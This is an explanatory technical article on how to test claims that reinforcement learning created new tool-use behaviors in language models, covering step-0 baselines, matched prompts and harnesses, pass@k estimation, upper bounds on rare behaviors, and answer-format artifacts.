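# Control baselines for claims that reinforcement learning created a new tool-use behavior

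## What it means to say that reinforcement learning created a tool-use behavior

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own graded attempts at a task rather than on examples that someone else wrote. Researchers use it to train models to call outside programs while solving a problem, most often a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written. Their papers often report that new behaviors emerged during training, such as checking an answer by running code. Testing whether RL created such a behavior requires comparing what the trained model does with what the same model did before, or with what some other training would have produced. Experimenters call such a comparison a control, or a baseline.

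Li, Zou and Liu (2025) make a typical claim in *ToRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open mathematics models, to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter. Late in training, the models made what the paper calls strategic tool calls, wrote less ineffective code, and switched between calculation and reasoning as the problem required. According to the paper, these capabilities "emerge without explicit instruction", through reward alone.

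Reinforcement learning created a tool-use behavior only if nobody told the model to behave that way, the model did not already do so, and the reward caused the change. Every training prompt included an instruction to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs", so the model was told to write code from the start, though not when to call the interpreter or how to use it for checking. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps, so the model was already writing code often when training began. For the finer behaviors, Li and colleagues print sample solutions from the later stages of training, which prove that the behaviors existed by then but cannot show that they were missing at the beginning.

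### How the training works

The starting checkpoint of an RL run is the exact model that the run begins from. It may be a pretrained base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, or a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example traces.

For each problem, the model produces several rollouts. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, including any tool calls and their outputs; ToRL drew 16 per problem. The harness is the code around the model that supplies the prompt, detects and runs tool calls, sets limits and reads the final answer. When the model finishes a block of code, the harness pauses generation, runs the code, inserts the result or error message, and lets the model continue. Solving a problem by interleaving text with tool calls is called tool-integrated reasoning. At the end, a checker compares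 the answer with the known solution. An outcome reward depends only on that comparison, so a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model wrote good code or none.

GRPO, the algorithm that ToRL used, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, meaning all the rollouts on the same problem. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Training then updates the model to make its own words in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable.

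A hypothetical example shows how this can spread a tool-use habit. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, and 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales both advantages by the same factor.) Suppose also that three of the correct rollouts and three of the wrong ones ran code to check the answer. The advantages of the rollouts that checked add up to 3 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3, and the advantages of those that didn't add up to 1 × 1.5 − 9 × 0.5 = −3. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward has no term for it, because checking was more common among the correct rollouts than among the wrong ones.

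Reinforcement learning can make a tool-use behavior more common even if the behavior did not cause the successes that were rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in the average of any fixed trait of a model's outputs over one update equals the covariance, across outputs, between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each output's probability. Traits that merely accompany success therefore increase too. In one experiment, a small model answered arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and the reward counted only correctness. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. Similarly, a tool-using model could learn to print intermediate values even if printing them did not help it succeed.

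### Why a run cannot directly reinforce what never happens

If no rollout contains a code check, the sum above has no term for one, so the update has no code check to reinforce. A group whose rollouts all fail or all succeed also contributes nothing, because all its advantages are zero.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this in a formula. A behavior that occurs in a fraction π of rollouts, with mean advantage Ā, gains weight (on a logarithmic scale) of

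Δθ = κη · π · Ā

with each batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. With π at zero the gain is zero, however useful the behavior would have been. The company's engineers acted on this. Their model rarely declined to answer questions beyond its knowledge, so they first put examples of declining into the supervised data, on the ground that a behavior "must be present before RL can reinforce it".

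The word "directly" is needed because learning can transfer between tasks. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine puzzle rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to switch when the usual tool fails, which still required switching to succeed on at least one of them.

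How often the behavior has to succeed for training to reinforce it depends on the amount of training. In these puzzles, a run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful use of it, and a 10% chance when about 10 were. At one level of rarity, no run with the ordinary amount of training learned the switch, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and their training recipe, but the reasoning applies to other settings. ToRL's settings, 128 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, produce about 205,000 rollouts in 100 steps. A behavior that the starting checkpoint shows once in a thousand rollouts would appear about 200 times in those steps even if its rate never changed. A researcher who read fifty outputs from the starting checkpoint would most likely find no case of the behavior,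 and might well report that it emerged during training.

### Four things that "emerged" can mean

In the weakest sense, saying that reinforcement learning created a behavior means that the behavior became more frequent. For example, a model that ran code in 40% of its rollouts before training now runs it in 80%. The relevant measure is the behavior rate, which is the share of rollouts that meet a fixed definition of the behavior, whether or not the answer is right. The change is called reweighting if the model already showed the behavior at a measurable rate before training.

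Before-and-after rates of a behavior mean little unless the test problems stay the same. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the share of one reasoning style after training closely matched the share of training problems that suited it. The rate of tool use can fall during training. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which also reports spontaneous code use, the share of responses with code first dipped and then rose, so a comparison that began at the bottom of the dip would exaggerate the gain. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) reports that tool use declined under RL until supervised examples were added.

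A behavior can also become more useful or reliable. A search agent might make two queries per question both before and after training, but after training more of the queries might return the passage that holds the answer. The number of calls is a poor guide to this kind of improvement. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models trained on outcome reward alone made more tool calls than the estimated maximum that a correct solution could reasonably need. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate learning to attempt a call from learning to succeed with it. They studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. Training mostly reduced the harm from tool use, such as calls that led the model to wrong answers when it would otherwise have been right. It made limited progress in using the tool to correct answers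 that would otherwise have been wrong. Tool use became more reliable, but most readers would not take "learned to use the tool" to mean this.

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning made previously unsolvable problems solvable. For instance, a trained search agent correctly names the nationality of a film's director in at least one of 64 attempts, while the starting checkpoint failed in all 64. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts gives a correct answer. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of rollouts. The number must be stated because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any string of text, so almost every problem would count as solvable with unlimited attempts.

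In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability expansion, which is growth of this set, from efficiency improvement, which is a higher success rate on problems that both models can solve. On 100 questions that require two dependent searches, their trained agent solved five that the starting checkpoint missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the starting checkpoint solved. These six are discordant problems, meaning that only one of the two models solved them, and six is a small number to base a conclusion on. Capability and efficiency can also move in opposite directions. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

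The strongest claim is that the trained model shows a behavior that the starting checkpoint did not produce at any measurable rate. For example, the trained model might compare the interpreter's output with its own derivation and reopen the problem when they disagree, while thousands of rollouts from the starting checkpoint in the same harness show no such behavior. The number of rollouts matters because zero cases in 64 is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 4.6%, which is more than enough for RL to reinforce. This is the most natural reading of "emerge", but samples from the end of training support it less than they support the weaker readings.

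A model can become able to solve new problems without acquiring any new behavior. Zhai and colleagues report that the set of problems their model could solve grew, and they attribute this to a reweighting of strategies the model already had. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution needs four steps and the untrained model gets each one right 20% of the time. All four go right in 0.16% of attempts, so 64 attempts yield a success only about one time in ten. If training raises each step's success rate to 80%, then 41% of single attempts succeed, even though no step is new. Whether the combination itself counts as new is partly a matter of definition, so a paper should define the behavior and the rule for detecting it before counting instances.

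### Rival explanations for a rising curve

The usual evidence that RL created a tool-use behavior is a plot of tool use against training steps. The curve can rise for several reasons even if RL did not create the behavior.

The model may already have had the behavior before RL. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math wrote its reasoning as code in 65% of responses before any RL, with no interpreter to run it. ToRL started from a model in the same family. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) also trained a Qwen2.5-Math model and, in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, recorded code in more than 85% of responses from the early stages of training.

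The prompt and harness may instead have elicited the tool-use behavior. A model has little reason to write code if it has no interpreter or hasn't been told that its code will run. Wording alone can matter a good deal. The blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a deliberately spurious prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, relative to the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

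A rise in accuracy may also come from the tool itself. An interpreter multiplies large numbers correctly whether or not the model calling it has been trained with RL. The natural comparison is a text-only RL run with the same model, data, reward and budget but no tool. ToRL includes such a run, and its larger model scored 14 points higher than the text-only version on a competition benchmark. That gap still combines the help the interpreter would have given anyway with whatever the model learned about using it.

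When SFT comes before RL, the supervised data may have taught the behavior. *MENTOR* (2025) recommends a short supervised warm-up for models that cannot yet make working tool calls, because RL would otherwise mix learning the call format with learning when to call. This is sensible, but part of the behavior then comes from the examples. *ASTER* (2026) started from one model and varied only the supervised data, and the checkpoints already differed in how they used tools before RL began. According to *ToolVision* (2026), RL in practice "primarily sharpens" what SFT has introduced.

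The most troublesome alternative explanation is that the training procedure amplifies whatever behavior is already common, even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with rewards unrelated to correctness, and the share of its responses that reasoned in code still rose from 65% to over 90%. Accuracy also rose, but other model families often showed no comparable gains. Researchers still dispute the cause, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the disagreement. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with such rewards as a routine diagnostic.

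| Rival explanation | Control that tests it | Result that favors the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior was already there | The starting checkpoint, sampled many times | The behavior occurs at a measurable rate |
| The prompt or harness elicited it | The untrained model with the same prompt, tools and limits | The untrained model's rate is close to the trained model's |
| The tool did the work | A text-only RL run, read beside the untrained model with and without the tool | The tool adds about as much accuracy before training as after |
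| Supervised data taught it | The supervised checkpoint, measured before RL | The rate is already high there, and was low before SFT |
| Training amplifies whatever is common | RL with a random or format-only reward | The curve rises anyway |

More than one row can apply to the same run. ToRL started from base models, so it added no supervised tool-use examples that could explain the curve. The prompt, the model's existing tendency to write code, and the training procedure could each still help explain it, and each needs to be measured separately.

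## Giving the untrained model the same tools and a fair chance to use them

The easiest control requires no training. The experimenter runs the starting checkpoint on the test problems in the same harness as the trained model and records what it does. If the starting checkpoint already checks its answers by running code about as often as the trained model does, RL did not create that behavior.

The comparison works only if both models have the same tool, the same limits on tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the same rules for when a response ends, and the same program for reading the final answer. *PRIOR* (2026), which studied models that can enlarge parts of an image and run code, allowed eight tool calls and 8,192 tokens in its tests because those were the limits during training. Matching is harder when the limits change during training. Bai and colleagues,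 for example, raised the number of permitted tool interactions from two to four as training went on. If the starting checkpoint were tested with two and the trained model with four, the trained model could score higher just because it had more interactions, so both should get four.

The test should record the behavior rate and accuracy over all problems. *PRIOR* counts a response as tool-using only if the harness actually tried to execute a call, so a passing mention of code does not qualify. Accuracy on only the responses that used the tool can be misleading, because two models may call the tool on different questions, and a model that called it only on easy ones would seem more skilled than it is.

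The measurement has to come at step 0, before the first training update, because models learn a harness's conventions quickly. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared a reward for correct answers with a reward for correct formatting alone. The two runs improved almost identically for the first 15 steps, and the paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format. A plot that begins at step 15 would omit this early improvement.

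Bai and colleagues' curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come close to a step-0 measurement. They told the model in the prompt that "if needed, you can choose to write python code to enhance your reasoning", and that an executor would run the code and return the results. The share of responses with code was above 85% in the earliest steps and later approached 100%, so training could add at most 15 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that mathematics models see a lot of code before RL begins. They also interpret an early drop in response length as a move from textual reasoning to tool use, which is hard to reconcile with a code rate that was already so high. The model may have learned to write less text around its code.

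The first rollouts on a training plot are not quite a separate test of the starting checkpoint, and the presence of code doesn't show how often the model used it to check an answer. The starting rate also depends on more than the model. ToRL's code rate started at only about 40% in the same model family, with a different prompt and harness, so a researcher can't use another paper's step-0 rate as a baseline.

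### Four prompts and what each can show

An experimenter who uses only one prompt can't tell whether the model lacks a behavior or just wasn't asked for it. Running four prompts on the same problems distinguishes these cases fairly well.

| Prompt | What it contains | What it means if the behavior appears |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The problem alone; the harness executes nothing | The model does this even without a tool, for example by writing code that nobody runs |
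| Tool available | A description of the tool and how to call it, with use left optional | The model chooses to use the tool this way |
| Tool use instructed | An instruction to use the tool, perhaps for a named purpose such as checking | The model can do it on request |
| Worked demonstrations | Two or three solved problems that include tool calls | The model can follow the pattern after seeing it |

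The difference in accuracy between the first two rows measures how much the tool helps the model before any training. The difference in behavior rate between the second and third separates inclination from ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting checkpoint checks its answers with code in 3% of responses when the tool is optional and in 60% when the prompt asks for checking, and that the trained model does so in 65% with the optional prompt. RL has then taught the model to do unasked what it could already do when asked. That is a real and possibly valuable change, but it is a change in when the model checks. If the starting checkpoint managed only 5% on request and 8% after demonstrations, the claim that RL taught it to check would be much stronger. (The demonstrations here appear only in the prompt. Training on them would be a different control.)

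One of the four prompts should match the training prompt word for word. This would be the second prompt for Bai and colleagues, whose training prompt left code optional, and the third for ToRL, whose training prompt told the model to use programs.

Prompting can sometimes reproduce the rise in tool use seen with RL. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer either through its screen or by calling software functions directly. A training bonus for calling functions, given whether or not the task succeeded, raised the adoption rate from 0.02 to 0.29 when the model always chose its likeliest next token. Adding documentation for the functions to the prompt, with no training, tripled the calls that the documentation suggested. Neither change improved accuracy. After RL, the calls ran without error at least 98% of the time, but calls to the harder functions never achieved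 the intended result, failing in all 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace and all 16 format conversions.

### Choosing the wording on held-out problems

The wording of each of the four prompts matters, so the experimenter should try several versions of each on a set of problems that appear in neither the training data nor the test, then run the best version of each once on the test problems. The best version should be the one with the highest accuracy if the claim is about accuracy, or the highest behavior rate if the claim is about behavior, because the prompt that produces the most correct answers may not produce the most tool use.

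Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test problems would overstate the untrained model's accuracy. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the experimenter tries each once on 100 problems. The standard error of each score is 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 58%.

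The search should include the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) varied the temperature for nine models and found that accuracy changed by up to 15 points. It recommends tuning the temperature separately for each model and averaging at least ten runs on small tests, because one question on the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition changes the score by more than three points.

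Both models should have the same tool and the same limits, since these determine what a model has the opportunity to do. Prompt wording and temperature should be tuned separately for each model because they affect how well it uses that opportunity, and a setting that suits one model can handicap the other.

The choice of chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, can change the untrained model's score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official template sharply lowered the accuracy of two Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy it had before training when no template was used. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to do worse without their template, so no single choice is fair to every starting checkpoint.

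The trained model must get the same prompt search as the untrained one. Otherwise the untrained model gets the best of ten prompts while the trained model gets only one, which reverses the original unfairness. The trained model may also do poorly with any prompt other than the one it saw throughout training. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems without tools, using questions that the base model could answer in repeated sampling but did not answer by default. With its own prompt format, the trained model answered 46% of these on one benchmark and 28% on another. With the base model's prompt, it answered 19% and 14%. Switching prompts therefore removed at least half of the apparent gain on these questions, but not all of it. Running each model with both its own best prompt and the other model's would expose this dependence.

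### How a harness can hide a behavior

A harness has to recognize a tool call before it can run one, and Bai and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the harness waits for a stop marker that announces the tool's output, so good code may never run if the model doesn't produce the marker immediately afterward. In the second, the harness runs any complete, well-formed block of Python. They chose the second to make training more stable, but the choice also affects what a step-0 test can detect. If the harness requires the marker, a trained model has had many chances to learn it, because only marked calls returned results, while the starting checkpoint has had none.

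Keyword detection creates the same problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) used separate training and test harnesses, and both identified tool calls by a particular keyword. A starting checkpoint that wrote sensible calls without the keyword would have appeared never to use tools.

Base models also have trouble ending a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, show an untrained model's attempt at an algebra problem, in which it repeats the question and then the word "Highlight" over and over, without ever giving an answer. Better stopping rules or a clearer prompt might fix some of these failures, but a longer prompt can make things worse. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined models that review their own answers, and divided each change in accuracy into a part due to content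 and a part due to format. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a prompt worded to encourage the model to work through every option again often led it to run out of tokens before stating its answer, and the format part fell from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of 1. The content part was not sensitive to wording.

The program that reads the final answer can also distort the comparison. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) scored the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 with two graders. The base model won by 10.8 points with the standard grader but by only 0.8 with a more flexible one. The stricter grader hurt the model with more training, so this error doesn't always favor RL.

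Some researchers correct for formatting differences by grading base models more leniently. On one task, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) converted the reference answers to a different fraction notation for base models only, because those models often used it. This was reasonable, but a rule applied to only one of two models can create a difference between them as easily as remove one. Accepting both notations from both models avoids the problem.

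### How much of a gain can be format

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of an apparent RL gain came from the answer reader. The models had learned mathematics through RL, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on other subjects, where researchers often take a gain as a sign that the training generalized. Lyu generated responses from each base model and its RL-trained successor, then scored the same responses twice. The first scoring used answer readers copied from public code, most of which look first for a letter inside a special answer box. The second used one fixed reader that also accepts an answer stated in plain text, such as "the correct answer is B". If the copied reader reports a gain g₁ and the fixed reader a gain g₂, the share of the gain due to format is

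(g₁ − g₂) / g₁

On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, RL raised the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points when the answer reader accepted only boxed answers. With the fixed reader, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points, so answer format accounted for 68% of the original gain. Across four publicly released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three tests, the fixed reader reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, a pooled format share of 82%. The base models had mostly stated their answers in text, and RL led the models to box many of them.

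The result holds up reasonably well under Lyu's checks. The share was 77% when other language models replaced the fixed reader, and 79% with a prompt that explicitly asked for the box. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the models and the reader. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, the share was only 2.1%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked and the trained version rarely did so unasked. With only one such pair, it's unclear whether size, recipe or base model made the difference. The four smaller pairs all come from one family of releases, and Lyu did not reproduce the evaluations behind any published score.

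The check Lyu applied to answers also works for tool calls. The experimenter saves the full responses of both models and counts calls twice, once with the harness's detector and once with a tolerant one that accepts any complete code block or recognizable query. Suppose the harness finds calls in 20% of the starting checkpoint's responses and 80% of the trained model's, while the tolerant detector finds them in 55% and 82%. The gain shrinks from 60 points to 27, so more than half of the apparent rise in tool use came from the model learning to write calls that the harness accepts.

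When the harness misses a tool call, it returns nothing, so the model continues without the result or invents one. A better parser can later recover an answer written outside the answer box, but for missed calls, recounting the saved responses only shows how often the model tried to use the tool. Finding out what it would have done with the output requires running the model again in a harness that accepts its calls.

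### Low baselines in published work

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely discussed papers on RL for reasoning. They compared each paper's reported accuracy for its starting model with the figure from the model's official release or from the standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much lower. In several, even the trained model scored below the official or standardized figure for its starting model. The likely causes of the low baselines included answer formats, parsing, temperature and token limits.

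*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Shao and colleagues reported a starting accuracy of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the reported accuracy by 21.4 points, to about 70%, but roughly 15 of those points only bring the model up to the higher baseline. Wang and colleagues' paper was another of the seven. They trained a smaller model from the same family on a single problem and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the starting model. In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attribute only 8.6 points of the rise to anything beyond format correction.

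A reader of the audit commented that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every score, including the trained model's, and leave the gain intact. The audit compared published numbers and did not re-score the trained models, so it could not rule this out. The auditors agreed that re-scoring everything in one setup would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They accepted the milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

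Hochlehnert and colleagues scored publicly available RL-trained models and their starting models in the same setup. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for the starting model, so a gain of 12 to 15 points remained with a fair baseline. But most RL runs that started from models already trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, showed no significant improvement, including one set whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. A low baseline can thus account for part or all of a reported gain, and the only way to know which is to test both models together.

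### When the prompt itself supplies the behavior

Someone defending an RL claim can object that a prompt is not a neutral test. A demonstration of a solver running code to check an answer shows the model how to check and implies that the user wants it to. If the starting checkpoint then checks its own answers, the behavior may have come from the prompt, just as the trained model's may have come from training. Success with a prompt therefore would not prove that RL only reweighted something the model already did.

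The objection is correct, but it applies much less to some prompts than to others. If both models receive the training prompt, nothing in that prompt can explain a difference between them. The starting checkpoint's behavior rate under that prompt also matters most for reweighting, because the rollouts that RL reinforced came from the same prompt. An instruction to check adds one idea, though the model must still be able to carry it out. Demonstrations add the most, because they supply both the call format and a pattern to copy.

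An experimenter can separate the effect of teaching the tool format from the effect of showing the disputed behavior by writing demonstrations that leave the behavior out. For example, three worked problems might use code for the main calculation but never for checking. If the rate of checking then rises from 2% to 30%, the model probably had the habit and lacked only the format. If checking appears only after demonstrations of checking, the model may already have had the behavior or may have learned it from the examples.

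Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without demonstrations to a starting model with them. They say RL should at least beat prompting, which is a good argument about whether the training was worth doing but doesn't settle whether the behavior was new.

A failure to elicit the behavior is also only limited evidence that the untrained model lacks it. After ten prompts fail, an eleventh might still work, particularly with a base model, which can be sensitive to small changes in format. A paper that claims its starting checkpoint could not be prompted into a behavior should include every prompt tried and release the raw responses, so that others can look for tool calls the harness missed.

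## Sampling the untrained model many times

When ten prompts fail to bring out a behavior, the starting checkpoint may lack it or may show it too rarely for a few rollouts to catch. Drawing hundreds of rollouts on each problem, with the prompt, tools and limits fixed, can help distinguish these cases. This takes computing time but no training. It also measures how often the behavior appears before training, which matters because RL can directly reinforce only what turns up in its rollouts.

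### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one rollout, it fails k independent rollouts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The experimenter doesn't know p and has only n rollouts, c of them correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The formula flattens out as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it lowers the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias:

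1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts all sets of k rollouts from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only wrong rollouts. Dividing the second count by the first gives the share of sets that fail. Any k of the n independent rollouts are themselves k independent rollouts, so the expected value of this share is the true probability that k rollouts all fail.

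With four rollouts (n = 4), one of them correct (c = 1), and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of them leave out the correct rollout, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using c/n as the success rate would have given 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. With hundreds of rollouts, the number of possible subsets becomes too large to compute comfortably. The code printed in *HLS-Eval* (2025) avoids this by multiplying the terms (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracting the product from 1.

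*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes the rollouts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. Tool-using agents can break independence if, for example, files written by one rollout are still there when the next one starts. When n equals k, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise, so it can depend on one lucky rollout. Chen and colleagues drew 200 rollouts to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare starting checkpoints with RL-trained models. It set n to the largest k on each curve, which makes the right-hand end of the curve the noisiest part.

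### Why the average is not enough

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so two models could both have a pass@256 of 50% while solving different problems.

| Problem | Starting checkpoint, correct out of 256 | Trained model, correct out of 256 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 230 | Both solve it, the trained model far more reliably |
| B | 3 | 0 | The trained model may have lost it |
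| C | 0 | 40 | The trained model gained it, as far as 256 rollouts can show |
| D | 0 | 0 | Neither solves it |

Only problem C could support a claim of new capability, and problem B is evidence that training also did some harm. The averages hide both results, so on their own they would suggest that training did not change the capability boundary.

Yue and colleagues list the problems solved in part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The starting checkpoint solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, having lost four and gained one. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, drew Venn diagrams of the problems that each of three related models failed in 640 rollouts. Some problems became solvable after training and others stopped being solvable.

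Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, recommends releasing the number of correct rollouts for every problem and the number of problems that moved between solved and unsolved. In Zhou's experiments, average pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, however, the trained model no longer solved several hundred that the starting checkpoint had solved only rarely. The exact number is uncertain because one of Zhou's tables lists about 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group, while another lists only 201 across all groups.

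Some of the differences in a per-problem table are due to chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, a fresh batch of 256 rollouts will fail to solve it 37% of the time, so the same model can seem to lose a problem from one batch to the next. Sampling the starting checkpoint in two separate batches and counting the problems that only one batch solved shows how much of this variation to expect without training. A comparison between the starting and trained checkpoints is evidence of a training effect only if it produces more such problems.

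### Counting a behavior instead of a correct answer

The same arithmetic works for a behavior. The experimenter writes a detection rule, applies it to all n rollouts, and lets c be the number that match, whether or not their answers are right. The estimator then gives the chance that at least one of k rollouts shows the behavior.

If the starting checkpoint verifies an answer by running code in 0.5% of its rollouts, the chance of seeing this at least once in 256 rollouts is 1 − 0.995^256, or about 72%. A researcher who reads 20 rollouts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but the first training step with ToRL's settings samples 2,048 rollouts, of which about ten would include it.

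Rates this low occur in practice. Chen and colleagues show a programming problem that their Codex model solved with probability 0.005 per sample, so a hundred samples would include at least one correct program about 39% of the time.

The count has to be of rollouts that contain the behavior, not of total occurrences. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen3 base model used the word "Wait" an average of 0.3 times per response on competition problems, and that its RL-trained version used it 5.7 times. This is clear evidence that the model used the word before RL training. But an average of 0.3 could mean one "Wait" in 30% of responses or ten in 3% of them, and a small sample is much more likely to include the word in the first case. Behavior counts also need a per-problem table, because the behavior may cluster on certain problems. An overall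 rate of 0.5% could come from a model that shows the behavior in half its rollouts on one problem in a hundred and never on the rest.

A detection rule that makes occasional mistakes becomes a serious problem at large k. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of rollouts, it has a 72% chance of flagging at least one in 256, even if the model never shows the behavior. A claim that rests on a handful of matches therefore requires someone to read them.

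### What zero occurrences prove

If n rollouts contain no case of a behavior, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate r at which a run of n misses would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is large. The last column below shows how many cases one ToRL-sized training step would contain if the true rate were at the bound.

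| Rollouts with no occurrence | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases in 2,048 training rollouts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 94 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 6 |

A behavior can be absent from 1,024 consecutive samples and still occur several times in every RL training step. Theoretical results about what RL cannot reinforce, such as the one in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), assume a rate of exactly zero, which no finite sample can establish. The claim that a base model cannot do something means only that it does it below some rate with the prompt and temperature tested.

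Pooling rollouts across problems makes the bound much tighter. If the behavior never appears in 61,440 rollouts (256 on each of 240 problems), the upper bound on its average rate is about 0.005%. At that rate, 100 steps of ToRL's training would contain about ten cases. With so few, a run in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles would usually have failed to learn the behavior. This roughly indicates how rare a behavior must be before "RL reweighted it" is no longer the likelier explanation. The bound applies only to problems like those sampled, so they should come from the same distribution as the training problems.

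### How large k rewards guessing

Drawing more rollouts gives a better upper bound on a behavior, but also gives a model more chances to get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one uniformly at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, and at least once in 64 tries with probability of about 6%. A language model that has read the problem can usually rule out most of the range, so its guesses will be better than random ones.

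In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The starting checkpoint solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries, but guessing probably explains most of these successes, since uniform guessing over the 30 values would have a 99% chance of solving a given problem within 128 tries. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. Increasing the rollouts from 1,024 to 13,312 produced correct answers to additional problems, but a language model that reviewed the reasoning classified all of these new solutions as invalid.

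An experimenter can choose tasks that are harder to guess, such as programming tasks, since a program almost never passes a set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues filtered AIME 2024 by asking a base model to answer without reasoning. They dropped the problems it got right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time, judging them guessable, which cut the set from 30 problems to 18. They then read the reasoning on the hardest remaining problems. Of the six that the base model solved and they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution.

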